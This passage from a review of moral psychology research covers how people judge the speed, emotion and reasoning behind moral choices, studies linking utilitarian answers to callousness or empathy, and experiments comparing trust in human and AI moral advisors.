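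In their second experiment, 553 students read about a more disturbing choice. Pamela, who is struggling to support two children, works for a wealthy bachelor who has become obsessed with her son. He offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy, and she is suspicious of his intentions. Each student read that she either accepted or refused, and that she took either three seconds or three days to decide.

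In the second experiment, participants judged Pamela more harshly for selling her son after three seconds than after three days. They judged her slightly better for refusing after three seconds, but this difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = .09). The first experiment clearly showed both a penalty for a quick bad decision and a reward for a quick good one, but its participants compared a fast man and a slow man side by side, which may have made the contrast more noticeable.

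Participants also thought Pamela was more certain of her decision when she made it quickly. If she refused quickly rather than slowly, they thought her wish to protect her child outweighed her wish for money by more, and if she accepted quickly, they thought the money mattered more to her. After Critcher and colleagues accounted for how certain she seemed, speed no longer made a detectable difference to judgments of her character. As with the ratings of Brad, these statistical links fit the proposed explanation but can't establish the cause.

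Speed was not a proxy for emotion. Participants thought quick Justin was calmer and less impulsive than slow Nate, and they saw no clear difference in Pamela's case. These impressions did not explain their moral ratings. Observers seemed to judge which way the person was pulled and how strongly, so a fast decision should not be equated with a heartfelt one, or a slow decision with a cold one.

### A life against money, and a life against a life

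Observers interpret a pause differently depending on what the decision-maker might have been tempted to do. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied this using sacred values, their term for values that a community treats as too important to exchange for ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a child's life against money, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one child's life against another's.

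The researchers gave 228 people a story about Robert, who manages resources at a major hospital. In the taboo version, Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or keep the money for other hospital needs, such as equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, only one liver is available, and Robert must choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old boy. Robert either finds the decision easy and makes it quickly, or finds it very difficult and makes it only after much thought.

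Participants rated, among other things, how bad, foolish, unfair, immoral and disgusting the decision was. Tetlock and colleagues combined these ratings into a moral outrage score from 1 to 7.

| Choice | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Life or money: saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Life or money: kept the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Life or life: saved Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
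| Life or life: saved the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

When Robert spent the money to save Johnny, which most people would consider right, participants were far more outraged if he had taken a long time to decide than if he had decided quickly. When he kept the money, they were outraged either way, and the small difference between fast and slow decisions was not significant. But they were most willing to see him dismissed, or to end a friendship with him, when he had thought for a long time and then kept the money.

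The effect reversed when Robert had to choose which of two boys would get the only liver. Participants were less outraged when he had struggled with the decision, whichever boy he saved. Someone who quickly picks one child may seem not to have noticed that the other will die.

Tetlock and colleagues argue that some commitments rule out even making certain comparisons. A mother who works out a fair price for her son has in a sense already failed him, even if she turns the buyer down. On this view, deliberating longer makes the offense worse because the wrong lies in the deliberation. Pamela faced a trade-off of this kind. Critcher and colleagues' explanation would also fit Robert, because if he takes days to choose between Johnny and the money, the money must have tempted him. In the tragic case, neither option is a shameful temptation, so the delay can suggest that he took both lives seriously.

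The experiment can't show whether time or reluctance mattered more. Tetlock and colleagues always described Robert's slow decisions as difficult and his quick ones as easy, so participants might have reacted to his struggle alone. A million dollars' worth of equipment and good doctors might also save several patients, but the taboo version didn't tell participants how many, which someone weighing outcomes would want to know. Some may have thought Robert was comparing a boy's life with better salaries rather than with other people's lives.

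People also disagree about which trade-offs are taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked students from campus political groups about ordinary purchases, such as houses and legal services, and controversial ones, such as human organs, votes and the right to adopt orphans. The controversial trades caused much more outrage overall (4.48 against 2.68), and liberals, conservatives and socialists all objected to them. Libertarians hardly objected, though the researchers identified only 12. The socialists found even the ordinary purchases more offensive than the other groups did.

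In the same paper, Tetlock and colleagues report two experiments on another kind of forbidden reasoning, the use of base rates connected with race. A base rate is how common something is in a group, and careful statisticians often use one to estimate what is likely to be true of an individual. Participants committed to racial equality were the least likely to use these base rates and the angriest at people who did. They objected to using certain facts to judge people rather than to statistics in general.

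A sacrificial dilemma usually weighs lives against lives, so it resembles Robert's choice between the two boys. If people react to it in the same way, a speaker should lose less respect by treating the decision as hard. That fits the trolley experiment where participants thought better of a utilitarian judge who admitted difficulty. People could react differently to a recommendation that puts a dollar value on a life. A chatbot that carefully compares a child's life with the cost of treatment before recommending the treatment might offend some readers, even though they agree with its answer.

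### Emotion as evidence of concern

Barasch, Levine and colleagues (2014) found in six studies, reported in *Selfish or Selfless?*, that participants usually gave emotional donors more moral credit. Emotion seemed to convince participants that the donor had good moral character, even though the donor also benefited from the feeling. According to some theories, true altruism doesn't exist because people who do good get a pleasant feeling in return. If participants had reasoned this way, they should have given visibly moved donors less credit.

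However, in a conference summary of the research, Barasch and colleagues report that people approve of someone who feels good after giving, unless the person says that this feeling was the reason for giving. "I couldn't stop thinking about those families" and "donating always cheers me up" both mention emotion, but only the first is about the families. Participants seem to value emotion because they take it as a sign that someone cares about others, so an emotional speaker who is mainly concerned with himself should benefit less from showing it.

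Emotion can be useful evidence about how someone will behave. *Signaling emotion and reason in cooperation* (Levine, Barasch and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with prisoner's dilemma games, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Participants expected people who relied on emotion to cooperate more than people who relied on reason, and were generally right.

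That is the best evidence here that people have good reason to be wary of a reasoning partner, but the game makes reasoning look unusually selfish. Anyone who thinks through a prisoner's dilemma played only once will notice that defecting earns more. On the footbridge, the bystander gains nothing from either choice, and reasoning about how many people will live does not favor his own interests. People could learn from everyday dealings that calculating partners tend to look after themselves, and then wrongly apply that lesson to someone calculating on behalf of strangers.

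People may also guess someone's verdict from how they think. Rom's participants had inferred Brad's feelings from his decision, and *Judging Those Who Judge* (Rom, Weiss and Conway, 2017) also tested the reverse inference. Participants expected someone who relied on emotion to reject harm in a dilemma, and someone who relied on reasoning to accept it. For a role that required warmth, they also preferred a person who had rejected harm, and for one that required competence, they preferred a person who had accepted it.

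This makes distrust of reasoners harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher tells participants only that Anna decides with her head and Maria with her heart, and they trust Maria more. They might dislike how Anna thinks or expect her to sacrifice somebody. Keeping the decision the same solves that problem only if participants know what the decision is, as they did with Justin, Pamela and Robert.

Those stories also differ from chatbot evaluations because participants read a narrator's account of each decision, with no explanation from the person who made it. People rating a chatbot can read its explanation but can't observe how long or how hard it "thought" in any human sense, so they would have to infer concern or temptation from its words. They plausibly do, but an experiment about a man who decided slowly about a wallet doesn't establish that.

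### When people prefer slow thinkers

In other settings, people strongly prefer careful reasoning. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning tasks* (De Neys and Raoelison, *Communications Psychology*, 2025) reports 13 studies of this preference. Dolan describes the studies and quotes De Neys on how to interpret them in *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* (2025).

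In the first seven studies, participants read short descriptions of people who solved complex reasoning problems either quickly and intuitively or slowly and deliberately. Some descriptions said the person was usually right, some said usually wrong, and some didn't mention accuracy. Participants rated how intelligent and trustworthy the person was. They preferred deliberate thinkers even to equally accurate intuitive ones, and the preference was stronger when they knew nothing about accuracy. The first study had 239 participants, and the next six, with 184 to 241 each, found the same pattern.

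The researchers tried to make the preference go away. They gave both thinkers the same score, such as 95 percent correct, and changed the wording to suggest that the intuitive thinker had no need to spend longer on the problem. They also repeated the study in France and India. Each time, participants still preferred the deliberate thinker. In one study, participants could earn a bonus by correctly betting on which person would solve a problem, and they were far more likely to bet on the deliberate one.

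Participants did not need to think hard to reach this view. In the last four studies, some had only a few seconds to answer and others had to remember a complicated visual pattern while answering, but they still favored slow thinkers. In *Even Intuitive Thinkers Prefer Deliberative Thinkers*, Raoelison and De Neys (2026) asked another 241 people to rate six such descriptions, and these participants also rated deliberation above intuition.

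This doesn't contradict the wallet experiment, in which thinking longer made an honest man look worse, because the two sets of participants were judging different things. Taking time over a hard logic problem suggests that someone is making an effort, not that they are tempted to do wrong. "Trustworthy" in these studies also referred to whether people would rely on someone's answer. You might trust an accountant's arithmetic and still not want her to decide whether your mother should have an operation. The ratings covered the quality of people's thinking, so they don't show that participants saw deliberate thinkers as morally better.

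De Neys himself warns that people might prefer gut feeling in personal or value-laden decisions. Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) provide some support for this in *Deciding to be authentic*. In five experiments, they found that people favor intuition over deliberation when a choice should be authentic, meaning it should express who the person really is. In the last two, with 177 and 526 participants, they changed how important authenticity was to a decision. This affected how much people thought intuition should count and how willing they were to endorse advice from an expert or an algorithm.

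These participants said how someone ought to decide, but they didn't rate the character of someone who had decided in the wrong way. Still, the results suggest why the same careful analysis might impress people in one case and put them off in another. Spending a month comparing mortgages seems sensible, but a man who draws up a scoring table before saying whether he loves his fiancée may seem not to love her.

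Raters may read a moral dilemma as a problem with a right answer and reward a long, methodical reply as a sign of competence, or they may read it as a test of the speaker's values and want an immediate objection to killing. Their instructions could influence which reading they adopt, so we can't tell from the 13 studies which way the preference for deliberation will shift ratings of moral answers.

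De Neys and Raoelison also gave the descriptions to two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4, 240 times each. Both models rated deliberate thinkers as more intelligent and reliable, much as people had. But repeated answers from one model are less varied evidence than answers from 240 people, and both models are now several generations old. The models could have learned the preference from the human writing used to train their base models, from the ratings used to tune them as chatbots, or from both, and the experiment can't distinguish these sources.

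### Scientists, and people who moralize rationality

If people regarded detached reasoning as a moral defect in itself, they should be suspicious of those who do it for a living. Rutjens and Heine (2016), in *The Immoral Landscape?*, tested this indirectly for scientists in ten studies with 2,328 participants. Participants read about someone who had done something disturbing and decided which of two descriptions was more likely to be true of him. One gave an ordinary characteristic, and the other added that he was a scientist. The longer description can't be more likely, because everyone who fits it also fits the shorter one. If participants often choose it anyway, the behavior presumably matches their idea of a scientist.

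Participants made this mistake most often for violations of purity, such as disgusting or degrading acts. They also associated scientists with other offenses against a community's shared standards, but not with cruelty or unfairness. They thought scientists cared about those as much as other people did.

This result fits poorly with the idea that people see reasoners as heartless. If someone is dangerous because he can't feel for others, people should suspect him of cruelty first. Participants did describe scientists as robot-like, lacking in emotion and valuing knowledge over morality, and these stereotypes partly explained the associations. Rutjens and Heine conclude that people see scientists as capable of immoral conduct rather than as inherently immoral. The stereotype may also come as much from stories about reckless experiments as from any general view of logical thinking, so it is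 only loosely comparable to how people judge someone who calmly explains a moral choice.

Some people hold nearly the opposite view, that reasoning badly is immoral. Ståhl, Zaal and Skitka (2016), in *Moralized Rationality*, developed a questionnaire to measure how far people see relying on logic and evidence as a virtue, and failing to do so as a vice. They distinguished this from wanting to be rational oneself, which doesn't require thinking that irrational people are immoral. Across eight studies, the two attitudes were separate, and people's scores on the moral scale were stable over time.

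High scorers reacted more harshly to people who formed beliefs irrationally and were more inclined to want them punished. They were also more motivated to support a charity that works against the spread of irrational beliefs. A rater with these attitudes might think less of an emotional argument on moral grounds. Averaging across all raters could hide the disagreement between this rater and one who wants more feeling.

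But the questionnaire concerns how people form and evaluate beliefs, and it isn't clear how far the attitude extends to moral choices. Someone can think it shameful to ignore medical evidence and still hope that a stranger who finds his wallet will return it without stopping to think.

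## Are people who give utilitarian answers in fact less caring?

If people who give utilitarian answers do care less about others, observers are reasonable to suspect it. Psychologists have tested for this link by giving people sacrificial dilemmas and personality questionnaires, then checking whether the answers are related. They usually report the result as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. When r is near 0, one score is little help in predicting the other.

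### Callousness and empathic concern

Bartels and Pizarro (2011), in *The mismeasure of morals*, gave 208 undergraduates 14 sacrificial dilemmas and three questionnaires. One questionnaire, which included the item "I like to see fist-fights", measured psychopathy, meaning a personality style of low empathy, callousness and thrill-seeking rather than a diagnosis. The other two measured Machiavellianism (cynicism and readiness to manipulate people) and how meaningless life seemed. Students who scored higher on each questionnaire were more willing to accept the sacrifices, with correlations of 0.38 for psychopathy, 0.35 for Machiavellianism and 0.21 for meaninglessness. The correlations remained when the researchers controlled for gender and the wish to make a good impression.

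The largest of these correlations, 0.38, means that psychopathy scores accounted for only about 14 percent of the variation in students' answers (0.38 squared). Other researchers have usually found weaker links. Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017), in *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment*, tested 191 students and found one significant link with utilitarian answers (r = 0.15), for impulsive and self-defeating traits rather than callous ones. Participants' answers were not very consistent across dilemmas, so the study could have missed a modest link. But they also cite their earlier meta-analysis of 23 studies, which found a correlation of only 0.16 between psychopathy and utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas.

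Empathic concern, the tendency to feel warmth and compassion for someone in distress, is closer to what most people mean by caring. Gleichgerrcht and Young (2013), in *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, measured it in three online experiments with 1,339, 896 and 513 volunteers. People who would push the man off the footbridge averaged 20.5 on the empathic concern scale, compared with 24.4 for those who would not. The gaps were similar for smothering a crying baby and for taking a patient's organs against his will. The reported effect sizes, between 0.46 and 0.64, match a formula that assumes groups of equal size, but only about one participant in six accepted each of these killings. The published averages and spreads imply somewhat larger effects, about 0.64 to 0.87.

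The gap was also quite specific. People who would divert the trolley with a switch had about as much empathic concern as those who would not. Those who would push were no worse at taking another person's point of view, and people who would cheat on their taxes scored about the same on empathic concern as people who wouldn't. People who rejected both the push and the switch scored about the same as the largest group, who would flip the switch but not push, so refusing every sacrifice did not indicate unusual compassion.

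Bartels and Pizarro point out that these findings can't show whether utilitarianism is correct, since a theory isn't false just because unpleasant people agree with it. They were criticizing the practice, common among psychologists at the time, of treating utilitarian answers as right and other answers as errors.

### Concern for the greater good

Someone might feel little warmth for others and still want to do as much good as possible. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) looked for this attitude in four online studies of Americans, reported in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*.

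In the first study, 194 people answered four sacrificial dilemmas and rated how acceptable they found business misconduct, such as an underpaid executive padding his expense account by about $3,000 a year. Those who endorsed the sacrifices were more lenient about misconduct (r = 0.25) and scored higher on psychopathy (r = 0.29). They also had slightly less empathic concern (r = −0.14), though this correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. A committed utilitarian has no obvious reason to excuse the executive, who was breaking the rules for his own benefit.

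The other studies tested more directly for impartial concern. In the second, 283 people imagined receiving a $100 bonus, and those who endorsed more sacrifices said they would give slightly less of it to a charity for people in poor countries (r = −0.12). That link disappeared when the researchers controlled for psychopathy. Among the 190 people in the third, views on sacrifice had no detectable relation to views on real moral questions, such as whether well-off Westerners must help poor people abroad. In the fourth, 232 people considered dilemmas in which doing the most good meant giving up their own comforts or putting family or country second, and their answers also had no detectable relation to their views on sacrifice.

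The evidence of callousness was also inconsistent. In the third study, psychopathy scores did not predict answers to the sacrificial dilemmas. In the fourth, participants could donate part of a real bonus of up to $1, and those who approved of the sacrifices gave about as much as those who didn't. People with high psychopathy scores also gave about as much as everyone else, so the test may have been too weak to detect differences in generosity. The sums were small, and 41 percent of participants gave nothing.

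These four studies suggest that people who accept sacrifices are, on average, somewhat more callous than others and no more devoted to the general good. But when Kahane and colleagues later gave 282 people the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and several other questionnaires, the scale's two parts correlated very differently with the other measures.

| Measure | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
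|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Psychopathy | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Feeling of closeness to all humanity | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Amount of an imaginary $100 bonus given to charity | 0.40 | 0.03 (not significant) |

People who endorsed impartial beneficence, the view that strangers' welfare should count equally, reported more empathic concern. A French adaptation of the scale, described in *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, produced nearly the same correlations with empathic concern and psychopathy. But the pattern may not hold everywhere. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* (Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2025) notes that the links with empathy were reversed in a Turkish version. It also cites an American study in which exceptionally altruistic people strongly endorsed impartial beneficence.

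Some of these caring people also accept sacrificing one person to save others. In the sample of 282, people who scored higher on impartial beneficence rated killings like the footbridge push as less wrong (r = −0.21). Kahane and colleagues found this puzzling because their 2015 studies had shown no such link. They suggest the wording may have mattered, since the earlier dilemmas asked what "you" should do and the later ones asked about someone else.

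### Two reasons for the same answer

A person may accept a killing because she cares about the people it would save or because she doesn't much mind killing. An ordinary sacrificial dilemma can't distinguish these reasons, so psychologists have used process dissociation, which pairs each dilemma with a version in which the harm would do more damage than good. According to *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, psychologists first developed the method for research on memory.

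Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) give the crying baby dilemma as an example in *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies*. In the usual version, soldiers will kill everyone in hiding unless someone smothers the baby. In the paired version, the soldiers will only capture the townspeople and make them work in quarries. Concern for outcomes favors smothering the baby in the first case but not in the second, while aversion to harm opposes it in both.

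The method estimates the strength of each tendency by assuming that a person decides as follows:

1. With probability U, concern for outcomes settles the matter. She accepts the harm only when it does more good than damage.
2. If it doesn't, then with probability D, aversion to harm settles the matter, and she rejects the harm in both versions.
3. If neither tendency settles it, she accepts the harm in both versions.

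She therefore rejects pointless harm with probability U + (1 − U) × D, and useful harm with probability (1 − U) × D. Subtracting the second from the first leaves U. Dividing the second by 1 − U gives D.

Suppose Clara and Tom, who are invented, each answer ten pairs of dilemmas.

| | Clara | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected killing that would save more lives | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Rejected killing that would do more damage than good | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
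| Concern for outcomes (U) | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |
| Aversion to harm (D) | 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8 | 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 0.44 |

A conventional test would treat Clara and Tom as equally utilitarian, because each accepted six of the ten useful killings. But Clara cares more about outcomes and is also more averse to harm. Tom accepted half of the killings that would make things worse, so he seems less bothered by killing in general.

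Wu and colleagues gave six such pairs to 1,170 young people in China. Participants accepted the harm 46 percent of the time when it led to a better outcome and 32 percent of the time when it did not. Much of what looks like utilitarian judgment in ordinary dilemmas may therefore have little to do with the number of people saved. People with more of the callous, manipulative traits that psychologists call primary psychopathy had less aversion to harm, but no more or less concern for outcomes than other people. Those with more impulsive and antisocial traits also had less aversion to harm but, unexpectedly, more concern for outcomes.

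In *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, Conway and Gawronski (2013) showed experimentally that concern for outcomes and aversion to harm can change separately. Giving participants a second mental task weakened only their concern for outcomes, while encouraging empathy strengthened only their aversion to harm.

Conway also co-wrote the main reply to the 2015 studies, *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* (Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues, 2018), which draws on process dissociation and on the judgments of philosophers. Philosophers who call themselves consequentialists, meaning that they judge acts by their results, endorsed sacrificial harm more often than those who favored duties or virtues. But according to a post in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, other people may give the same answers for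 different reasons. The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, because a callous person and a person anxious to save lives can both accept the sacrifice, and a sample of ordinary people will include both kinds.

Process dissociation is also imperfect, because a high D score could reflect compassion, obedience to a rule or a general reluctance to act. A newer method, the CNI model, estimates that reluctance separately. *Norm conflicts and morality* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, 2026) summarizes CNI results suggesting that people higher in psychopathy are more willing to sacrifice lives and also less sensitive to whether the sacrifice does any good. This would make them more like Tom than like a calculating utilitarian.

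But Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer also object that the CNI model assumes outcomes influence people equally in every version of a dilemma, even though saving five lives is a much stronger reason to act than preventing mild discomfort. The formulas for Clara and Tom rely on a similar assumption, so their scores are rough estimates at best.

### Careful thinkers

Observers may also suspect that someone who reasons carefully about a killing must lack feeling. According to Wu and colleagues, Patil (2021) found that people with better reasoning ability gave more utilitarian answers. *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Simpson, 2024) extends this link to cases where the person deciding would have to sacrifice herself. Utilitarian answers in those cases are hard to attribute to callousness.

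Reflection can also support deontological tendencies. Byrd and Conway (2019), in *Not all who ponder count costs*, found that doing well on arithmetic reflection problems predicted only stronger utilitarian tendencies, while doing well on logical ones predicted both stronger utilitarian and stronger deontological tendencies. Someone who thinks logically may therefore take both the five lives and the wrongness of killing more seriously. In Kahane and colleagues' sample of 282, people who enjoyed effortful thinking were no more likely than others to endorse either part of utilitarianism.

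### What one answer reveals about one person

A real difference between groups can still be a poor guide to individuals. Consider a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom are callous. If 40 percent of the callous people would push the man off the footbridge, compared with 20 percent of everyone else, then only 40 of the 220 people who would push are callous. These invented numbers produce a correlation of about 0.14, close to the 0.16 in the meta-analysis.

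An observer who learns that a stranger would push should raise her estimate of the chance that he is callous from 10 percent to about 18 percent. If he would refuse, she should lower it to about 8 percent. But if she concludes that everyone who would push is callous, she will be wrong about 82 percent of them and will miss the 60 callous people who refused.

Acting on weak evidence can be sensible when a mistake could do serious harm, as when choosing a babysitter. The observers in Everett and colleagues' experiments also seem to have reacted to roughly the right cases. They trusted people less for endorsing the push but not for endorsing the switch, and only endorsing the push is associated with lower empathic concern. They were less accurate in judging a woman who put strangers first to be less warm, because people who endorse impartial beneficence tend to report more empathic concern.

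Even that impression may be partly true. In the fourth of the 2015 studies, people with higher psychopathy scores were more willing to put the greater good ahead of family and country (r = 0.19), perhaps because they had weaker attachments. But they were less willing to make sacrifices themselves.

It is harder to establish whether observers overreact to the footbridge answer, because their moral ratings can't be compared directly with real differences in character. Researchers could test this better by asking observers to guess each person's empathic concern score and comparing the guesses with the actual scores.

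### An argument about language models

These researchers all studied people, so any claim about whether the same cue works for a language model rests on argument rather than on their findings. In people, the cue works because one trait can affect several kinds of behavior. Someone who minds hurting others less may be more willing both to push a stranger and to mistreat a friend, so a willingness to push the stranger is weak evidence of a willingness to mistreat the friend.

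A detached tone might provide similar evidence, but the questionnaires and dilemmas didn't measure how participants talked. So even for people, the correlations are evidence about those who accept certain killings, and they don't directly support distrusting someone who merely sounds cold.

Raters have even less reason to rely on tone when judging a chatbot, because a developer or user can change its tone without changing its verdict. If the verdict and reasons stay the same, a change in tone gives raters no new reason to think the model would treat anyone badly. The correlations found in people don't apply to a model's verdicts either, because they describe differences among people, and a model may refuse to endorse a killing only because its developer trained it to avoid such recommendations.

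Still, a model's tone could be informative for other reasons. Language models learn from human writing, and callous people may be more likely both to recommend harm and to write about it coldly. A model could learn that association, so training it to sound colder might also make it more likely to recommend harm. If a model sounds indifferent without being asked to, its developer might also have paid little attention to how it treats users. Researchers would need to measure the strength of these links in models, because they can't infer it from the human studies.

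Raters can also test a model more directly than they can test a stranger. They can ask it whether to smother the baby when the soldiers would kill everyone, then ask again when the soldiers would only put people to work, and request each answer in both a warm and a flat style. A model that recommends smothering the baby in both cases has poor judgment, even if its answers sound warm.

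## Human and artificial moral advisors giving the same advice

In the trust experiments described earlier, participants believed that a person had given each answer. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, Myers and Everett (2025) examined what changes when the same advice comes from an "artificial moral advisor", their term for an AI system designed to help people make ethical decisions. Their four studies had 2,604 participants, all in the UK.

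Raters who choose between two chatbot answers usually know that a machine wrote both. A general distrust of machines would lower their opinion of both answers but might not change which one they chose. If raters judged a particular verdict or manner more or less harshly in a machine than in a person, however, that would affect the preference data.

### The same words from an expert and a machine

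Study 1 had 1,008 participants. Half read about human experts who draw on extensive training, and half about AI advisors that draw on the latest machine learning. Each participant then considered two of these four dilemmas:

- smothering a crying baby to save people hiding in a cellar
- crashing into one motorcyclist to prevent a pile-up that would kill many more people
- redirecting poisonous gas from a hospital room with several patients into a room with one
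- moving oxygen on a damaged submarine away from one unconscious person and toward a larger group

Myers and Everett classed the baby and motorcyclist dilemmas as using the victim as a means, and the hospital and submarine dilemmas as harming the victim as a side effect. Each participant saw one dilemma of each kind, with a different advisor for each.

Participants first said what they thought the right choice was. Then they read the advisor's recommendation, which began with "An important principle in ethics". The utilitarian advisor appealed to the greater good and said that killing one person would have better consequences overall. The non-utilitarian advisor said that killing people is just wrong, even when it has good consequences. The human and the AI used identical words. Neither justification expressed any feeling, so any difference in trust between the utilitarian and non-utilitarian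 advisors must come from the verdict or the reason given for it.

Participants rated how trustworthy the advisor was, how willing they would be to trust it on other issues, and how much they would blame someone who followed its advice. They rated the AI less favorably than the human on all three, although they still tended to rate its trustworthiness above the midpoint of the scale. Participants trusted the utilitarian advisor less than the one who refused when the victim was used as a means, but more when the harm was a side effect. This reversal was about the same for human and AI advisors.

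Besides learning whether the advice came from a human or an AI, participants read that the human drew on knowledge of ethics and similar cases, and that the AI drew on advances in machine learning about moral cases. They might have distrusted the AI because it is a machine, or because machine learning sounds like a poor way to decide whether to smother a baby. Myers and Everett also measured trust with a single question, so it is unclear whether participants doubted the AI's accuracy, honesty or motives.

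Lower trust doesn't always mean less influence. Myers and Everett describe an experiment by Krügel and colleagues (2023), who showed people ChatGPT's advice on a trolley dilemma and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a human advisor. The advice shifted people's views on the footbridge case to the same extent under both labels.

### What remains after accounting for agreement

About 70 percent of participants favored the sacrifice when the harm was a side effect, compared with 42 percent when the victim was used as a means. They may therefore have trusted whichever advisor agreed with them, as Bostyn and colleagues found with human partners.

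To check whether trust depended only on agreement, Myers and Everett scored how closely each participant's own view matched the advice, from −3 to 3. Participants scored 3 if they were certain that the gas should be redirected and their advisor recommended redirecting it, or if they were certain that it should not be and their advisor recommended leaving it alone. If only agreement mattered, both groups should trust their advisors equally.

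Agreement was by far the stronger influence on trust, but at the same level of agreement, participants trusted the refuser slightly more, even in the side-effect dilemmas. The utilitarian advisor's advantage in those dilemmas therefore seems to have come from how many participants wanted the sacrifice.

This kind of statistical control is limited because the researchers could not randomly assign people's moral views, so they were comparing people who opposed the sacrifice with people who favored it. If opponents are more trusting in general, refusers would appear to have a trust advantage that their refusal did not cause. Bostyn and colleagues could account for this because their participants first played with an unknown partner, but Myers and Everett had no similar measure.

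Study 2, with 1,030 participants, kept the baby and motorcyclist dilemmas to test instrumental harm and added two dilemmas to test impartial beneficence. One was a version of the earlier choice between keeping a lonely mother company and building houses for strangers. In the other, a father can donate to the Against Malaria Fund, which would save many children's lives, or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. The utilitarian advisor recommended building the houses and donating to the malaria charity.

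Participants again trusted AI advisors less. They also trusted utilitarian advisors less, by similar amounts in both kinds of dilemma. The lower trust in AI advisors and the lower trust in utilitarian advisors had different explanations.

| Dilemmas | Favored the utilitarian option | Opposed it | More trusted advisor | More trusted at equal agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: harm as a means | 42% | 46% | Non-utilitarian | Non-utilitarian |
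| Study 1: harm as a side effect | 70% | 18% | Utilitarian | Non-utilitarian |
| Study 2: instrumental harm | 45% | 47% | Non-utilitarian | Non-utilitarian |
| Study 2: impartial beneficence | 22% | 67% | Non-utilitarian | No detectable difference |

An advisor who recommended helping distant strangers contradicted two thirds of the participants. Once Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, the penalty for impartial beneficence disappeared, so participants apparently thought this advice was wrong without thinking worse of an advisor for giving it. Participants were almost evenly divided on instrumental harm, so disagreement could explain much less of the penalty there. The remaining penalty suggests that some participants who agreed with the sacrifice still had reservations about an advisor who would recommend it.

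The impartial advisors did not gain trust either. Myers and Everett had thought they might, since political leaders sometimes benefit from endorsing impartial beneficence and people might want similar impartiality from an advisor.

In Study 2, the remaining penalty for endorsing instrumental harm was larger for human advisors than for AI ones (p = .019). This difference is surprising if people see a calculating machine as the purest example of a cold reasoner, but it is not well established. Study 1 included the same two dilemmas, and the difference there was in the same direction but not significant (p = .167). Myers and Everett also cite an experiment by Young and Monroe (2019), in which people judged a self-driving car or a human driver in a dilemma resembling the switch case. Participants trusted humans more than AI and utilitarian decision-makers more than others, but the effect of the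 verdict didn't depend on whether a human or an AI had made the decision.

None of these experiments found that people penalized a machine more than a person for the same utilitarian verdict. Researchers who apply the earlier findings about human judges to chatbots therefore seem more likely to overestimate the penalty than to underestimate it.

### Machines that feel nothing

There was good reason to expect the opposite. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) found that North Americans consistently preferred humans to make decisions about parole, surgery and drone strikes. In most of their experiments, participants read about either a person or a computer making such a decision. They rated how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to have the job, and how much it could feel things such as pain, fear and happiness. The table gives average ratings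 on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Machine: capacity to feel | Human: capacity to feel | Machine: acceptable | Human: acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to grant parole | 1.20 | 3.70 | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Surgery that killed a child | 1.12 | 3.96 | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| Surgery that cured a child | 1.26 | 4.03 | 2.71 | 3.43 |
| Drone strike that killed four children | 1.08 | 3.05 | 1.65 | 2.77 |

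In the fatal surgery experiment, Bigman and Gray told participants that the computer was highly rational but "totally lacking in emotional compassion". They gave no such description in the other three experiments, and participants still rated the machine near the bottom of the scale for capacity to feel. The spread of fluent chatbots doesn't seem to have changed this perception much. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 AI systems and other entities, and judged ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock.

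It is less clear that people object to machine decisions because machines can't feel. Participants also thought the machines had less agency, or capacity to think and plan. In most of the experiments, low ratings for both agency and feeling helped explain why the machine seemed less acceptable, but when the surgery succeeded, only the low agency ratings helped explain it.

Bigman and Gray then tried making the computer seem more emotional. Some participants heard it say in an expressive voice that it had emotions, while others heard it say in a flat voice that it had none. The expressive version raised ratings of its capacity to feel from 1.14 to 1.95, but the acceptability of letting it decide about the surgery did not rise significantly (from 2.29 to 2.43). The researchers suggest that a computer with feelings may have seemed creepy, cancelling out any benefit. Because the experiment changed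 the computer's tone and its claims about itself together, it can't show how people would react to a warmer tone alone.

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that people judge machines more like they judge humans when the machines seem to have more agency, but not when they seem to have more experience (the capacity to feel). This also suggests that a perceived lack of feeling is not why people judge machines differently.

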